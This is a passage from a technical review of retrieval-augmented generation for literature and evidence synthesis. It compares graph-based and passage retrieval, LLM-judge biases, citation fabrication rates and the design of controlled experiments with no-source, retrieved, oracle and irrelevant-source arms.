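Graph systems can appear better partly because their answers are shorter. Komarov and colleagues, who were testing their own software, found that the graph system HippoRAG 2 scored 74.1 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, while a system that retrieves passages scored 55.3. HippoRAG 2 gives short answers by default, but the passage system wrote long ones that matched the short reference answers poorly. When the researchers told the passage system to answer briefly, it scored 71.7 and HippoRAG 2 scored 72.4. HippoRAG 2's prompt had not changed, so its drop from 74.1 to 72.4 gives an idea of the noise in these scores.

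However, HippoRAG 2 still led passage retrieval on questions that require linking several facts when both gave brief answers. On MuSiQue, which draws those facts from Wikipedia, it scored 54.4, compared with 36.6 for passage retrieval. BioASQ questions can often be answered from one abstract, so a graph adds little to a good passage search.

*Comparative Evaluation of Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (GraphRAG) and Conventional RAG*, a health economics pilot by Pandey, Kaur and colleagues, compared the two systems on evidence synthesis itself. The four authors, who all work for the company Pharmacoevidence, presented it at a conference in November 2026. Experts judged the graph system's reports to be more relevant, accurate and traceable. The abstract doesn't report the scores or the number of questions or experts, so it adds little to the larger tests.

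### Agents that search repeatedly

An agent could follow a chain without a graph by searching for the effects of exercise, reading about protein P, and then searching for protein P and memory. If this worked well, a review team could avoid building a graph. Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* with a benchmark called RAGSearch. They gave the same agents either a passage search or one of five graph methods and scored an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer.

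The Search-o1 agent decides when to search and condenses what it finds. GraphSearch splits the question into smaller ones and checks whether the evidence is sufficient. In a third version, the researchers trained the agents by rewarding correct answers. The table gives the average over three sets of multi-step questions, using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

| Method | Passages | Best graph | Gap |
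|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 25.2 | 52.4 | 27.2 |
| Search-o1 | 25.3 | 46.9 | 21.6 |
| GraphSearch | 33.0 | 64.6 | 31.6 |
| Trained agents | 27.9 | 53.5 | 25.6 |

Fan and colleagues write in their abstract that agents narrow the gap between graph and passage retrieval. With the two untrained agents, the gap averaged 26.6 points, 0.6 less than with a single search. Search-o1 reduced it to 21.6, but only because the graph version got worse while the passage version did not change. GraphSearch improved both versions but widened the gap, because it improved the graph version more. On simpler questions there was almost no gap to close, since the graph led by an average of 0.5 points with a single search.

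The comparison favours graphs in one respect, because the graph column shows the best of the five methods on each question set. This made little difference for the agents, since HippoRAG 2 was the best or nearly the best throughout. But a team that picked another method could score lower than with passages. Search-o1 scored 33.8 on HotpotQA with passages and 29.5 with RAPTOR, which builds a tree of summaries.

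The passage and graph searches may also have covered different collections. The stated source for passage search is the complete 2018 Wikipedia, and building a graph of that size with a language model would be very expensive. If the graphs covered a smaller collection, searching them was easier. On HotpotQA, however, Search-o1 found the right documents about as often with passages (79.4%) as with HippoRAG 2 (80.3%), yet scored about nine points lower with passages. The graph seems to have helped the model use the documents, at least on that set.

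Replacing the 7-billion-parameter model in Search-o1 with a 32-billion-parameter one narrowed the average gap over four question sets only from 7.8 to 7.2 points, and on MuSiQue the gap grew from 19.8 to 23.4. Both models are far weaker than the agents of late 2026, which can plan longer searches, so the result does not settle whether a current agent needs a graph.

*Question-Adaptive Graph Learning for Multi-hop Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a similar pattern for multi-step questions. Repeated searching did not help, while graph search generally did better than the other baselines. A model without retrieval scored low.

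### Choosing a method for each question

A system could also use the graph only for questions that need it. *RAGRouter-Bench* collects 7,727 questions about 21,460 documents to study such choices. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested every question with passage retrieval, graph retrieval, both together, and a loop that searches up to three times. The table gives the percentage of DeepSeek-V3's answers that GPT-4o judged correct.

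| Collection | Question | Passages | Graph | Both | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Fact | 11.1 | 90.2 | 83.7 | 10.3 |
| Wikipedia | Reasoning | 28.3 | 22.5 | 32.8 | 21.8 |
| Literature | Fact | 83.7 | 70.7 | 80.0 | 67.0 |
| Literature | Reasoning | 33.8 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 17.1 |
| Law | Fact | 54.9 | 61.6 | 72.2 | 49.5 |
| Law | Reasoning | 11.2 | 6.7 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| Medicine | Fact | 63.1 | 55.0 | 67.8 | 62.1 |
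| Medicine | Reasoning | 63.5 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 67.8 |

These results conflict with those of GraphRAG-Bench. The graph alone did worse than passages on reasoning questions in all four collections, and its only large win was on simple facts from Wikipedia. Those factual questions probably suited a graph because a language model generated them with the help of the collection's structure, as the Wikipedia set originally had only reasoning questions. The graph search was also generic, using personalised PageRank from 20 starting entities, and may be weaker than HippoRAG 2.

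Combining passages and the graph gave the best average on three of the four collections. It also used the most tokens, at 22,000 to 230,000 per question compared with 13,000 to 51,000 for passages alone. On medical reasoning questions, it improved results by half a point.

The benchmark is meant for training a router, a component that picks the method for each question. The figures suggest that choosing by question type alone would gain little. If a team used the method with the best average for a whole collection, switching methods by question type would add at most 6.5 points for any type, and often nothing. Picking the wrong method for the whole collection loses far more points, as the results for Wikipedia facts show. A review team with one collection could therefore test the methods on a few dozen of its own questions and keep the best one. A router that considered each question individually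 might do better than one based on type, but it would have to predict which method will succeed.

*RAGRouter-Bench* includes an unaided arm and reports zero accuracy for it. That is hard to believe for DeepSeek-V3 on questions about Wikipedia and medical textbooks, and it may reflect how the answers were marked. The result is not a sound measure of what retrieval adds.

### Missing links, wrong links and duplicates

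Errors in a graph multiply along a path. If each link is correct with probability 0.9 and the errors are independent, a path of three links, like the one from exercise to dementia, is entirely correct with probability

$$0.9^3 \approx 0.73$$

The effect of missing links compounds in the same way, and extraction software misses many more than 10% of them. Lin and colleagues took 106 sets of documents, each with 15 facts that people had verified, and measured what share of those facts appeared in the graphs that four tools built. The last two columns show that share squared and cubed.

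| Tool | Facts captured | Two-link path complete | Three-link path complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenIE | 29% | 9% | 3% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | 47% | 22% | 10% |
| KGGen | 66% | 44% | 29% |
| EvoKG | 71% | 51% | 36% |

A link reported in several papers is likely to be in the graph. If the software captures each report with probability 0.71, the chance that it captures at least one of three is about 98%. The links it misses are mostly those reported in only one paper, and these are often the ones that would make a new connection.

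A model that extracts more links usually extracts more wrong ones. Nishida and colleagues compared two extractors on PubMed abstracts in which annotators had marked links between chemicals and the diseases they cause. GPT-4o-mini, with a few examples in its prompt, found 90% of the marked links, but only 38% of the links it extracted were in the annotations. A set of small models trained for the task found 70% of the marked links, and 66% of the links they extracted were in the annotations. At those rates, a path of two extracted links would be correct about 15% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 44% with the small models. Some of the links counted as wrong may be true ones that the annotators did not mark.

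The researchers then built graphs from each set of links and asked GPT-4o questions such as which diseases two given drugs both cause. Each question had at least two right answers, and the score is the share of them that the response named. In the default setup, the score was 11.7% with the human-marked links, 7.7% with the small models' links and 4.8% with GPT-4o-mini's. Wrong extra answers do not lower the score, so it understates the harm from wrong links.

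All the scores in the table use human-marked links. Even with perfect links, the default setup did slightly worse than ordinary passage retrieval, partly because of the size of the units the search could fetch. The researchers grouped the links in three ways and turned each group into text, using either a language model or a fixed template that lists every entity and link.

| Group | Average entities | Text by language model | Text by template |
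|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters | 9.6 | 11.7 | 24.4 |
| One entity and its neighbours | 4.9 | 33.5 | 56.7 |
| One link | 2.0 | 24.7 | 28.6 |

Grouping each entity with its neighbours worked best, because large clusters made individual facts hard to find and single links separated facts that belong together. The template beat the language model because the model's summaries left out links, and a reader who asks for every disease that a drug causes needs all of them. The best score fell from 56.7% to 28.0% when GPT-4o-mini's links replaced the human-annotated ones.

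Duplicate entities break paths even when every extracted fact is right. Suppose the exercise paper uses the protein's full name, the memory paper uses an abbreviation, and the software creates a separate node for each. Then no path leads from exercise to dementia. With the same PageRank calculation as before, the two copies score 0.115 and 0.098. Sleep also scores 0.115, so the protein no longer stands out.

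The trained models in Nishida and colleagues' test matched about 91% of mentions to the right MeSH entry. The software can link two papers through a shared protein only if it matches the mention in each paper correctly, which at that rate happens about 82% of the time.

The opposite error is merging two different proteins that share an abbreviation. This creates a path that no paper supports, and it can be more harmful because the result looks like a discovery.

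A correct link can also be irrelevant to the question. *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models* (2026) gave Llama 3 8B parts of a graph built from UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies. Without the graph, the model answered no when asked whether the drug ibudilast is effective for multiple sclerosis. With the graph, it found a path from ibudilast to "CTRP Terminology" to multiple sclerosis and answered yes.

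The paper presents this as an example of transparent reasoning over several links, but the middle node appears to be a list of terms that includes both the drug and the disease. Appearing on the same list is not evidence that the drug treats the disease. A reader could spot the problem only because the system displayed the path. In a less obvious case, the reader would also need the type and source of every link.

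## High-level summaries of a field

Summarizing a field's main themes doesn't involve following a chain of links or applying eligibility rules. In Rahgozar and Mortezaagha's comparison, experts preferred the unaided answer for 20% of queries, and these were typically requests for such summaries. One possible reason is that the model may have learned the main themes in training. Another is that a broad question may give the search little basis for ranking passages, and a few passages cover only a small part of a large collection. An answer built from fragments may also read worse, and readers may care more about good prose than good sourcing.

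If the model already knows the themes, retrieval should add little on well-known topics but still help on obscure ones. If the search is at fault instead, a system that reads the whole collection should do better on any topic.

### A broad question and ten passages

Suppose a team has collected 500 papers on exercise and dementia and asks a retrieval system for the main themes. Every passage is on that topic, so the similarity scores are probably close together and the order probably depends on incidental wording. A passage containing the word "research" could outrank the results of the largest trial. This matters less if the collection includes review articles, because their introductions use the same general vocabulary as the question and one such passage can summarise dozens of studies.

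Without reviews, ten passages represent at most ten papers, or 2% of the collection, and possibly fewer. The literature system that Asai, He and colleagues (2024) built in *OpenScholar* gives the model ten passages for questions about several papers and allows up to three from the same paper, so an answer could rest on only four papers. If the papers were a random sample, the chance that *m* of them all miss a theme that makes up a share *s* of the field would be

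$$(1-s)^m$$

| Theme's share of the field | 4 papers | 10 papers | 50 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 60% | 8% |
| 10% | 66% | 35% | 1% |
| 20% | 41% | 11% | under 0.1% |

Ten papers are also too few to judge how much attention each theme has received. If 20% of a field's papers address a theme, a random sample of ten would include four or more of them about 12% of the time and none about 11% of the time. A real search does not sample at random, so it could do better or worse. An unaided model has learned from whatever its training data contained on the subject, which for a well-studied field probably includes many reviews.

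Retrieving more passages helps only up to a point. On computer science questions, Asai and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B wrote better answers with ten passages than with five, but its answers and citations got worse beyond ten. After further training on scientific text, the same model could handle 20. Even a random sample of 20 papers would miss a theme that appears in 5% of a field's papers more than a third of the time.

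### Summarising clusters and merging the answers

In *From Local to Global*, Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024) proposed that the system read the whole collection in advance. Microsoft's GraphRAG, which did poorly on the cancer guidelines discussed in the previous section, uses this method. They designed it for questions about a collection as a whole.

The software starts from a graph of entities and relations. The Leiden algorithm divides the graph into clusters whose members have many links to one another and few to the rest, then keeps dividing those clusters until they no longer split. In a graph about exercise and dementia, one cluster might contain falls, balance and strength training, and another might contain blood proteins and brain volume.

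A language model then writes a summary of each cluster. For the smallest clusters, it reads the descriptions of the entities and links, starting with the best-connected ones, until the prompt is full. If a larger cluster's descriptions do not all fit, the system replaces some of them with summaries of the sub-clusters. The system does all this once, before anyone asks a question.

When a question arrives, the software shuffles the summaries from one level of the hierarchy and divides them among several prompts. The model writes a partial answer from each prompt and rates its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The software discards the answers rated 0 and adds the rest to a final prompt, highest-rated first, until the prompt is full. The model writes the overview from that prompt. Every cluster can therefore contribute, even if its wording matches the question poorly, but the model's ratings determine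 which partial answers reach the final prompt.

Edge and colleagues tested the method on podcast transcripts of about 1 million tokens and news articles of about 1.7 million. From a short description of each collection, a language model generated five users, five tasks per user and five questions per task, or 125 questions. They compared three approaches: passage search, cluster summaries from four levels of the hierarchy, and a version that drew partial answers directly from the full text without a graph. An LLM judge chose the better answer in each pair.

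The judge rated the methods that covered the whole collection more comprehensive than passage search in 72% to 83% of comparisons, and more diverse in 62% to 82%. Passage search gave more direct answers. The researchers also counted the separate factual claims in each answer, a measure that does not depend on a judge's preference. Answers from passage search contained about 25 claims for the news and 27 for the podcasts, compared with 31 to 34 for the other methods.

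The claim counts did not differ significantly between cluster summaries and the full text, so the gain seems to come from covering the whole collection. The clusters mainly reduce the number of tokens this takes. For the podcasts, the highest-level summaries used about 27,000 tokens per question, compared with just over a million for the full text. The summaries still used more than three times as many tokens as the 8,000-token prompt for passage search, and building the index took 281 minutes.

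The experiment did not test an unaided model or use human judges. A model could have answered some of the questions, such as which current health topics might fit into a school curriculum, without reading anything.

### Later tests of cluster summaries

In *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025), Zeng, Luo and colleagues found the same weakness in other tests of graph systems. In one common procedure, a model reads the beginnings and ends of a collection's documents and writes questions. For a Harry Potter novel, this produced a question about how to predict box office success, which no system could answer from the book.

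They also found that LLM judges favour longer answers and whichever answer they read first, and sometimes change their verdict when they judge the same pair again. Two sets of answers from the same system, LightRAG, should tie, but swapping their order changed the win rate by more than 30 points.

Zeng and colleagues judged every pair of answers in both orders, matched answer lengths and repeated the evaluation several times. They also generated new questions from parts of the graph and the text behind them. LightRAG beat passage search by 72% to 28% under the usual procedure, but passage search was slightly ahead under the new one. The best graph system, FastGraphRAG, mostly led by less than 10 points. Questions drawn from the graph should favour graph systems, if anything, so the smaller gains are convincing. But many of these questions were about single entities or relations, so the result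 is weaker evidence about true overviews.

*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025; revised for a 2026 conference) used four collections with human-written summaries. Llama 3.1 8B generated all the answers. The table shows ROUGE-2 scores, which measure how many pairs of consecutive words an answer shares with the human summary. "Local" search collects the entities near those in the question, and "global" search uses the high-level cluster summaries.

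| Collection | Passages | HippoRAG 2 | GraphRAG, local | GraphRAG, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY (stories) | 10.1 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 7.0 |
| QMSum (meetings) | 6.3 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| ODSum (stories) | 9.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| ODSum (meetings) | 8.8 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 5.6 |

Global search scored lowest on every collection, but ROUGE-2 penalises answers that make the same point in different words, which hurts a system that works from summaries. On BERTScore, which compares meaning through embeddings, passage search beat global search by only one or two points on three collections and trailed it by nearly six on SQuALITY. The amount of text does not explain why GraphRAG trailed. Local search used about 10,200 tokens per question on one collection, compared with 2,300 for passage search, but passage search scored slightly higher when given a similar amount.

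Most of the questions in these collections ask about a particular person or event, and the high-level summaries had dropped much of the information needed to answer them. The results show that a team should not use global search for everything, but they do not contradict Edge and colleagues on questions about a whole collection.

Han and colleagues also repeated the LLM judging with the answers in both orders. For QMSum, the table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the judge preferred GraphRAG to passages.

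| Search | Criterion | Judge | GraphRAG first | GraphRAG second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Comprehensiveness | GPT-4o | 97 | 12 | 54 |
| Local | Comprehensiveness | GPT-5.4 | 44 | 12 | 28 |
| Global | Comprehensiveness | GPT-4o | 59 | 0 | 29 |
| Global | Comprehensiveness | GPT-5.4 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Local | Diversity | GPT-4o | 91 | 82 | 87 |
| Local | Diversity | GPT-5.4 | 62 | 38 | 50 |
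| Global | Diversity | GPT-4o | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Global | Diversity | GPT-5.4 | 59 | 56 | 57 |

In the first row, GraphRAG wins almost every comparison when its answer comes first and loses heavily when it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 54%, which looks like a tie but mostly reflects the judge choosing whichever answer came first. Order also affected GPT-5.4, but less.

Some verdicts did not depend on which answer came first. GPT-5.4 rated passage search more comprehensive than global search in both orders, the opposite of the 2024 result. GPT-4o reached the same verdict on average, but it chose global search in 59% of comparisons when the global answer came first. For diversity, GPT-4o strongly favored global search in both orders. Han and colleagues conclude that this advantage is stable, but GPT-5.4 chose global search in only 57% of comparisons. The percentages for this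 collection all fit a test of 34 questions, and with so few, 57% could easily be chance.

A system can also combine cluster summaries with passages. Naiff, Alves and Pinto (2026) tried this in *Beyond Vector Search*, using 22 questions about five papers on the climate of the Amazon. Their system retrieved much more of the needed information than their earlier passage-based system, but its median correctness score stayed below 0.40 out of 1 with all seven judges. They also changed the embedding model, the reranker and the number of passages, so it is unclear whether the summaries caused the gain in retrieval.

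### The same models with and without search

None of these experiments included an unaided model, so they cannot explain why experts would prefer one. Asai and colleagues did compare the same models with and without retrieval. Their system, OpenScholar, searches 45 million open-access papers as well as the web. The model drafts an answer, criticises it, searches again for anything missing and checks that claims have citations. Ai2 announced in *Now in Nature* (2026) that *Nature* had accepted the paper, and has since built a report-writing tool on this work.

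The 2024 preprint scores answers in three ways. For 100 computer science questions, answers receive a rubric score from 0 to 100 based on key points that experts listed. For 108 questions from computer science, physics and biomedicine, an LLM judge rated organisation, relevance and coverage from 1 to 5. Citation F1 combines the share of claims that have a supporting citation with the share of citations that support their claim. The citation F1 figures below come from the computer science questions.

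| Model | Condition | Rubric score | Quality (1–5) | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unaided | 41.9 | 3.79 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ten passages | 46.7 | 4.22 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, further trained | Full OpenScholar | 51.1 | 4.12 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Unaided | 44.9 | 3.82 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Ten passages | 48.5 | 4.24 | 24.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Full OpenScholar | 52.5 | 4.03 | 45.9 |
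| GPT-4o | Unaided | 45.0 | 4.01 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | Ten passages | 52.4 | 4.03 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o | Full OpenScholar | 57.7 | 4.51 | 39.5 |

Adding ten retrieved passages raised the rubric scores by 4 to 7 points, and the full system raised them by 8 to 13. Part of this gain comes from the scoring rules. The experts' key points determine 60% of the score, and length, expertise, citations and excerpts determine the other 40%. An unaided model has no excerpts and few real citations. If those four criteria counted equally, citations and excerpts would together account for 20 points, more than any of the gains.

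The quality scores exclude citations. Adding ten retrieved passages raised the scores by about 0.4 for the two Llama models but by only 0.02 for GPT-4o, which would be consistent with the stronger model already knowing most of what the passages contained. GPT-4o gained half a point only with the full system, which ran extra searches and let it criticise and revise its draft. Unaided GPT-4o could not revise its draft, so either the extra searches or the revision could explain the gain.

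The clearest difference is in the citations. Unaided GPT-4o cited an average of 5.7 papers per computer science answer, of which 4.5 did not exist, and in biomedicine 5.0 of 5.2 did not exist. The 8-billion-parameter version of OpenScholar invented none. Its citation F1 was 47.9, which means that the real papers it cited often did not support the sentence citing them, or that sentences lacked a citation, although the measure gives no credit when a neighbouring sentence carries the citation.

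Sixteen experts then compared answers to the 108 questions with answers that other experts had taken about an hour each to write.

| System | Organisation | Coverage | Relevance | Rated useful | Preferred to the expert's answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unaided | 4.63 | 4.06 | 4.50 | 69.7% | 31.9% | 13.8% |
| OpenScholar, 8B model | 3.82 | 4.30 | 4.00 | 72.1% | 50.8% | 12.3% |
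| OpenScholar, GPT-4o | 4.47 | 4.38 | 4.30 | 80.0% | 70.0% | 6.8% |

Unaided GPT-4o scored highest on organisation and relevance, but the experts preferred its answers over the human-written ones far less often than they preferred OpenScholar's. Coverage was the only quality on which both OpenScholar versions outscored GPT-4o.

The size of the gap is less certain because the experts never compared the model answers with each other. They also seem to have judged the human answers differently depending on which model's answer they were paired with. The published differences imply that the experts rated about 84% of the human answers useful next to unaided GPT-4o, but only 58% next to OpenScholar with GPT-4o, possibly because a short answer looks less complete beside a long, detailed one.

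OpenScholar's GPT-4o answers were 2.4 times as long as the human ones. To test whether experts preferred them for their length, the researchers cut 50 of them to about 333 words. Experts rated these better than or equal to the human answers in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full-length answers, so length was probably not the main reason for the preference.

The choice of questions favoured retrieval. The researchers asked specialists to write questions about the most recent literature, where an unaided model should be weakest. Summarising the main themes of an established field is a very different task. This may be why these experts favoured retrieval, while Rahgozar and Mortezaagha's experts often preferred the unaided model for summaries.

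### Organisation, coverage and sources

Retrieved passages can make an answer less organised, but the model that writes the answer matters more. The smaller OpenScholar model scored 0.8 points lower on organisation than unaided GPT-4o, whereas OpenScholar with GPT-4o scored only 0.16 points lower. A strong model can apparently combine passages with little loss of organisation.

An outline also helps. In *SciRAG* (2026), Ding, Zhao and colleagues have GPT-4o write an outline, use it to plan the searches and criticise the draft, and then edit the new evidence into the text. The system scored 69.0 on the same 100 computer science questions. Without the outline, it scored 52.1, almost the same as GPT-4o with ten passages in the earlier test, and its answers became fragmented. Removing any other component lowered the score by only about 10 points.

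Ding and colleagues report the same score for unaided GPT-4o as *OpenScholar* does, so they probably did not measure it again. They also did not test an unaided model with an outline. In MedMeta, working in steps without any sources closed most of the gap for the stronger models, so part of the 24-point difference between SciRAG and unaided GPT-4o may come from planning. SciRAG's answers improved with one or two levels of follow-up searches but got worse with more.

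Readers seem to pay little attention to sources. Asai and colleagues read 59 of the explanations experts gave for their preferences. Coverage appeared in 29% of them, relevance in 23%, organisation in 12% and citations in 9%. The gap between the last two is small, since about seven explanations mentioned organisation and five mentioned citations. These readers rewarded the breadth of an answer more than its fluency.

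The experts spent about five minutes on each comparison, too little time to open the cited papers. An invented reference doesn't lower an answer's rating if nobody looks it up. This kind of preference test can therefore show that an overview is broad and readable, but not that its claims can be traced to sources.

### Established and obscure topics

The share of citations a model invents depends heavily on the topic. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025) examined literature reviews GPT-4o wrote on three mental disorders.

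| Topic | Citations | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 68 | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 29% |

For binge eating disorder, the rate was 17% in general reviews and 46% in more specialised ones. Both figures come from a few dozen citations, and across all three disorders the difference between general and specialised reviews was not significant. These rates are well below the 79% to 95% for GPT-4o in the OpenScholar test. One likely reason is that specialists wrote narrow questions for that test, while depression is among the most heavily studied topics in psychiatry.

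A model can therefore summarize the themes of a field correctly and still cite studies that don't exist. On a topic newer than its training data, the summary would miss the themes too, and a reader couldn't tell from the text that they were missing.

Systems that search can still miss the right sources. *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) drew 21,400 questions in 75 fields from published survey articles and listed about eight points that a good answer to each should cover. It tested 18 systems, some unaided, some with a single search and some that searched repeatedly. No system in the first two groups covered more than 70% of the points, and the best in the third, Perplexity's deep research, covered 75%.

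The gap of about five points looks small, but the test may understate what search adds. About 39% of the test's points came from a language model that saw the question but not the survey, so they favour what models already know. The researchers also removed questions with widely varying answers, which might well have included requests for the main themes of a field.

The points that required a particular paper were the hardest. Even the best agent fully covered fewer than 11% of these, compared with 48% of the points about limitations and 49% of those about comparisons. As in TaxoBench, a low score here is partly a matter of taste. Still, a report with real citations may miss the key studies.

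A strong unaided model may be enough for an introduction to a well-studied field, provided that the reader ignores its reference list. The system needs to search when the topic is recent or little studied, or when others will check the text's claims. Checking only that the links work is not enough to catch invented references, because 64% of the digital object identifiers (permanent article links) that GPT-4o supplied for such references were valid but led to unrelated papers.

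## Designing a fair comparison

Several of the comparisons above changed more than one thing. In Rahgozar and Mortezaagha's comparison, the retrieval system could plan and revise, while the unaided model apparently could not. The benchmark on cancer guidelines had no unaided model. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by running one model on the same questions under four conditions, or arms, that differ only in the sources the model receives.

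### Four arms on one model

- **No sources:** the model receives only the question.
- **Retrieved sources:** it also receives whatever the search returns.
- **Oracle sources:** it receives exactly the right studies, such as those that human reviewers included.
- **Irrelevant sources:** it receives as much text as in the retrieved arm, but none of it helps to answer the question.

Let $S_N$, $S_R$, $S_O$ and $S_I$ be the average scores in these arms.

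| Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $S_O - S_N$ | Worth of perfect evidence |
| $S_O - S_R$ | Loss in retrieval |
| $S_N - S_I$ | Harm from distraction |

The net effect of retrieval is the worth of perfect evidence minus the loss in retrieval:

$$S_R - S_N = (S_O - S_N) - (S_O - S_R)$$

Suppose a model scores 60 with no sources, 64 with retrieved sources, 76 with oracle sources and 52 with irrelevant ones. Retrieval adds only 4 points, but oracle sources add 16, so a better search could help a great deal. Irrelevant text lowers the score by 8 points, so some of the 12-point gap between retrieved and oracle sources may come from distracting passages rather than missed studies. If the oracle score were only 64, improving the search would not help, and the team would need to find out why the model gains so little from the right studies.

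With only the first two arms, a disappointing result is hard to explain. In *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), retrieval slightly lowered scores on healthcare exam questions in English and Spanish. The model may have used the passages badly or relied on its own knowledge, or the passages may not have been relevant enough. An oracle arm would have tested the last explanation directly.

Poor passages can push a model below its unaided score, as conventional RAG did to GPT-5.4 on medical questions, so the no-source score is not a lower bound on what retrieval can achieve. Researchers sometimes treat it as one, with the oracle score as the upper bound, as in *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA* (2026). In that paper's oracle arm, F1 stayed below 40% on most of the datasets even though the models had the right passage, so better search alone could not have produced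 good scores.

The arm with irrelevant passages needs the most care, because adding text also makes the prompt longer, which can lower accuracy by itself. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) kept the number and length of the passages fixed and swapped those that competed closely with the right one for real passages that competed less. The accuracy of two small models partly recovered, so some of the harm came from the competing content rather than the length.

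Models can easily ignore random passages, so testing with them understates the harm that a real search can do. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), adding one distracting passage to a complete set of relevant ones cut performance by more than 26% on questions that require two facts and by about 14% on those that require three or four. For a systematic review, a team could run its ordinary search and remove every eligible study from the results, leaving near misses such as the trial that compared aerobic exercise with stretching classes.

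A team concerned about false sources can add a fifth arm that supplies them, as *MedMeta* does with negated abstracts. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) uses software to replace the answer in the oracle passage with an invented one, which shows whether the model follows the passage or its training.

### Instructions and answer length

The arms should also share a prompt. A strict instruction to answer only from the supplied context does not work in the no-source arm, which is why Fasolino's test could not separate the effect of the passages from that of the prompt. The instruction also makes results from the irrelevant-passage arm harder to interpret, because a model that declines to answer there is following the prompt, and its refusal is little evidence of distraction.

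One solution is to tell the model in every arm to use the documents if they help and otherwise to rely on its own knowledge. The no-source arm then has an empty list of documents. If the team plans to use the strict instruction in practice, it can run the three arms with sources a second time under that instruction. If the model plans, splits the question into sub-questions or revises its answer in the retrieval arm, it should also do so in the unaided arm, since these steps alone can raise scores considerably.

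Retrieved sources can change how much a model writes, and judges may reward longer answers. The simplest control is a word limit in the prompt. Adjusting scores for length afterwards is less satisfactory, because a change in length can be part of retrieval's effect. If a retrieved guideline lets the model replace three paragraphs of general advice with one specific recommendation, the adjustment may remove some of the benefit the team wants to measure.

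### Memorised reviews and leaked answers

If a model was trained on a published review, it scores higher without sources, and retrieval looks less useful. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* estimated that this kind of contamination affected about 25% of questions in public medical sets for MedGemma 27B and 12% for Llama 3.3 70B. Both models were noticeably less accurate on 200 questions that seemed uncontaminated.

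The retrieval arm can also gain an unfair advantage by finding a benchmark's answers online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that search the web while answering medical benchmark questions. The main agent tested could find the answers online for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark. When it retrieved a leaked answer, it was right more than 95% of the time on most benchmarks. For 60 of 100 questions sampled from another benchmark, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages that contained both the question and its answer. The researchers estimate that such leaks raised measured performance by up to 4%.

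For evidence synthesis, the team should remove the published review from the retrieval collection, along with any later article that repeats its conclusion. Otherwise the model can copy the answer and appear to have combined the trials. If the system searches the web, the team should keep a record of every page it opens.

The main protection against memorisation is to use reviews published after the model's training data ends. Hempel, Sysawang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, took background questions from 20 published reviews and five not yet published, whose answers the models cannot have read.

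Sometimes no material published after the models' cutoffs is available. The 67 cases in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* come from books published between 2020 and 2023, before the cutoffs of all the models tested, so comparing older and newer cases would reveal nothing. Newer material may also differ in difficulty. In *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026), accuracy at extracting data from news documents was no lower for the 27 of 60 published after the cutoffs, but those 27 were mostly uniform articles from major outlets, which are easier to extract from.

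The oracle arm shows roughly how hard each set of reviews is for a model that has the right evidence. Suppose the unaided score drops from 3.0 on older reviews to 2.4 on newer ones, while the oracle score is 3.2 on both. The two sets are then probably about equally hard, and the drop of 0.6 reflects what the model had learned in training. If the oracle score also falls, the newer reviews may be harder. The check is imperfect, since a memorised conclusion can raise the oracle score too.

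In training, the model gains legitimate knowledge of the trials but also memorises reviewers' conclusions. To separate the two, a team could test it on new reviews that include only old trials. The model may know those trials, but it cannot have read what the reviewers concluded from them. Testing on reviews of recent trials instead measures how much retrieval helps someone updating a review. These reviews favour retrieval, so a team should report the results on them separately.

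### Five models with and without a guideline

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) compared each model with itself in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*. They wrote 50 questions about the German guideline on oral cavity cancer, and five models answered each question with and without the five best-matching passages from the guideline. Both arms used the same system prompt.

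Claude Sonnet 5, which was not one of the tested models, scored the accuracy of each response from 1 to 5. It was given the question, a reference answer and the response, but not the model or condition that produced the response. It also flagged hallucinations, defined as claims that contradict the reference answer or established knowledge, or that invent specifics.

| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain (95% interval) | Hallucination without | Hallucination with |
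|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 0.94 (0.58 to 1.30) | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 0.86 (0.50 to 1.22) | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 0.72 (0.36 to 1.08) | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 0.30 (−0.07 to 0.66) | 28% | 4% |

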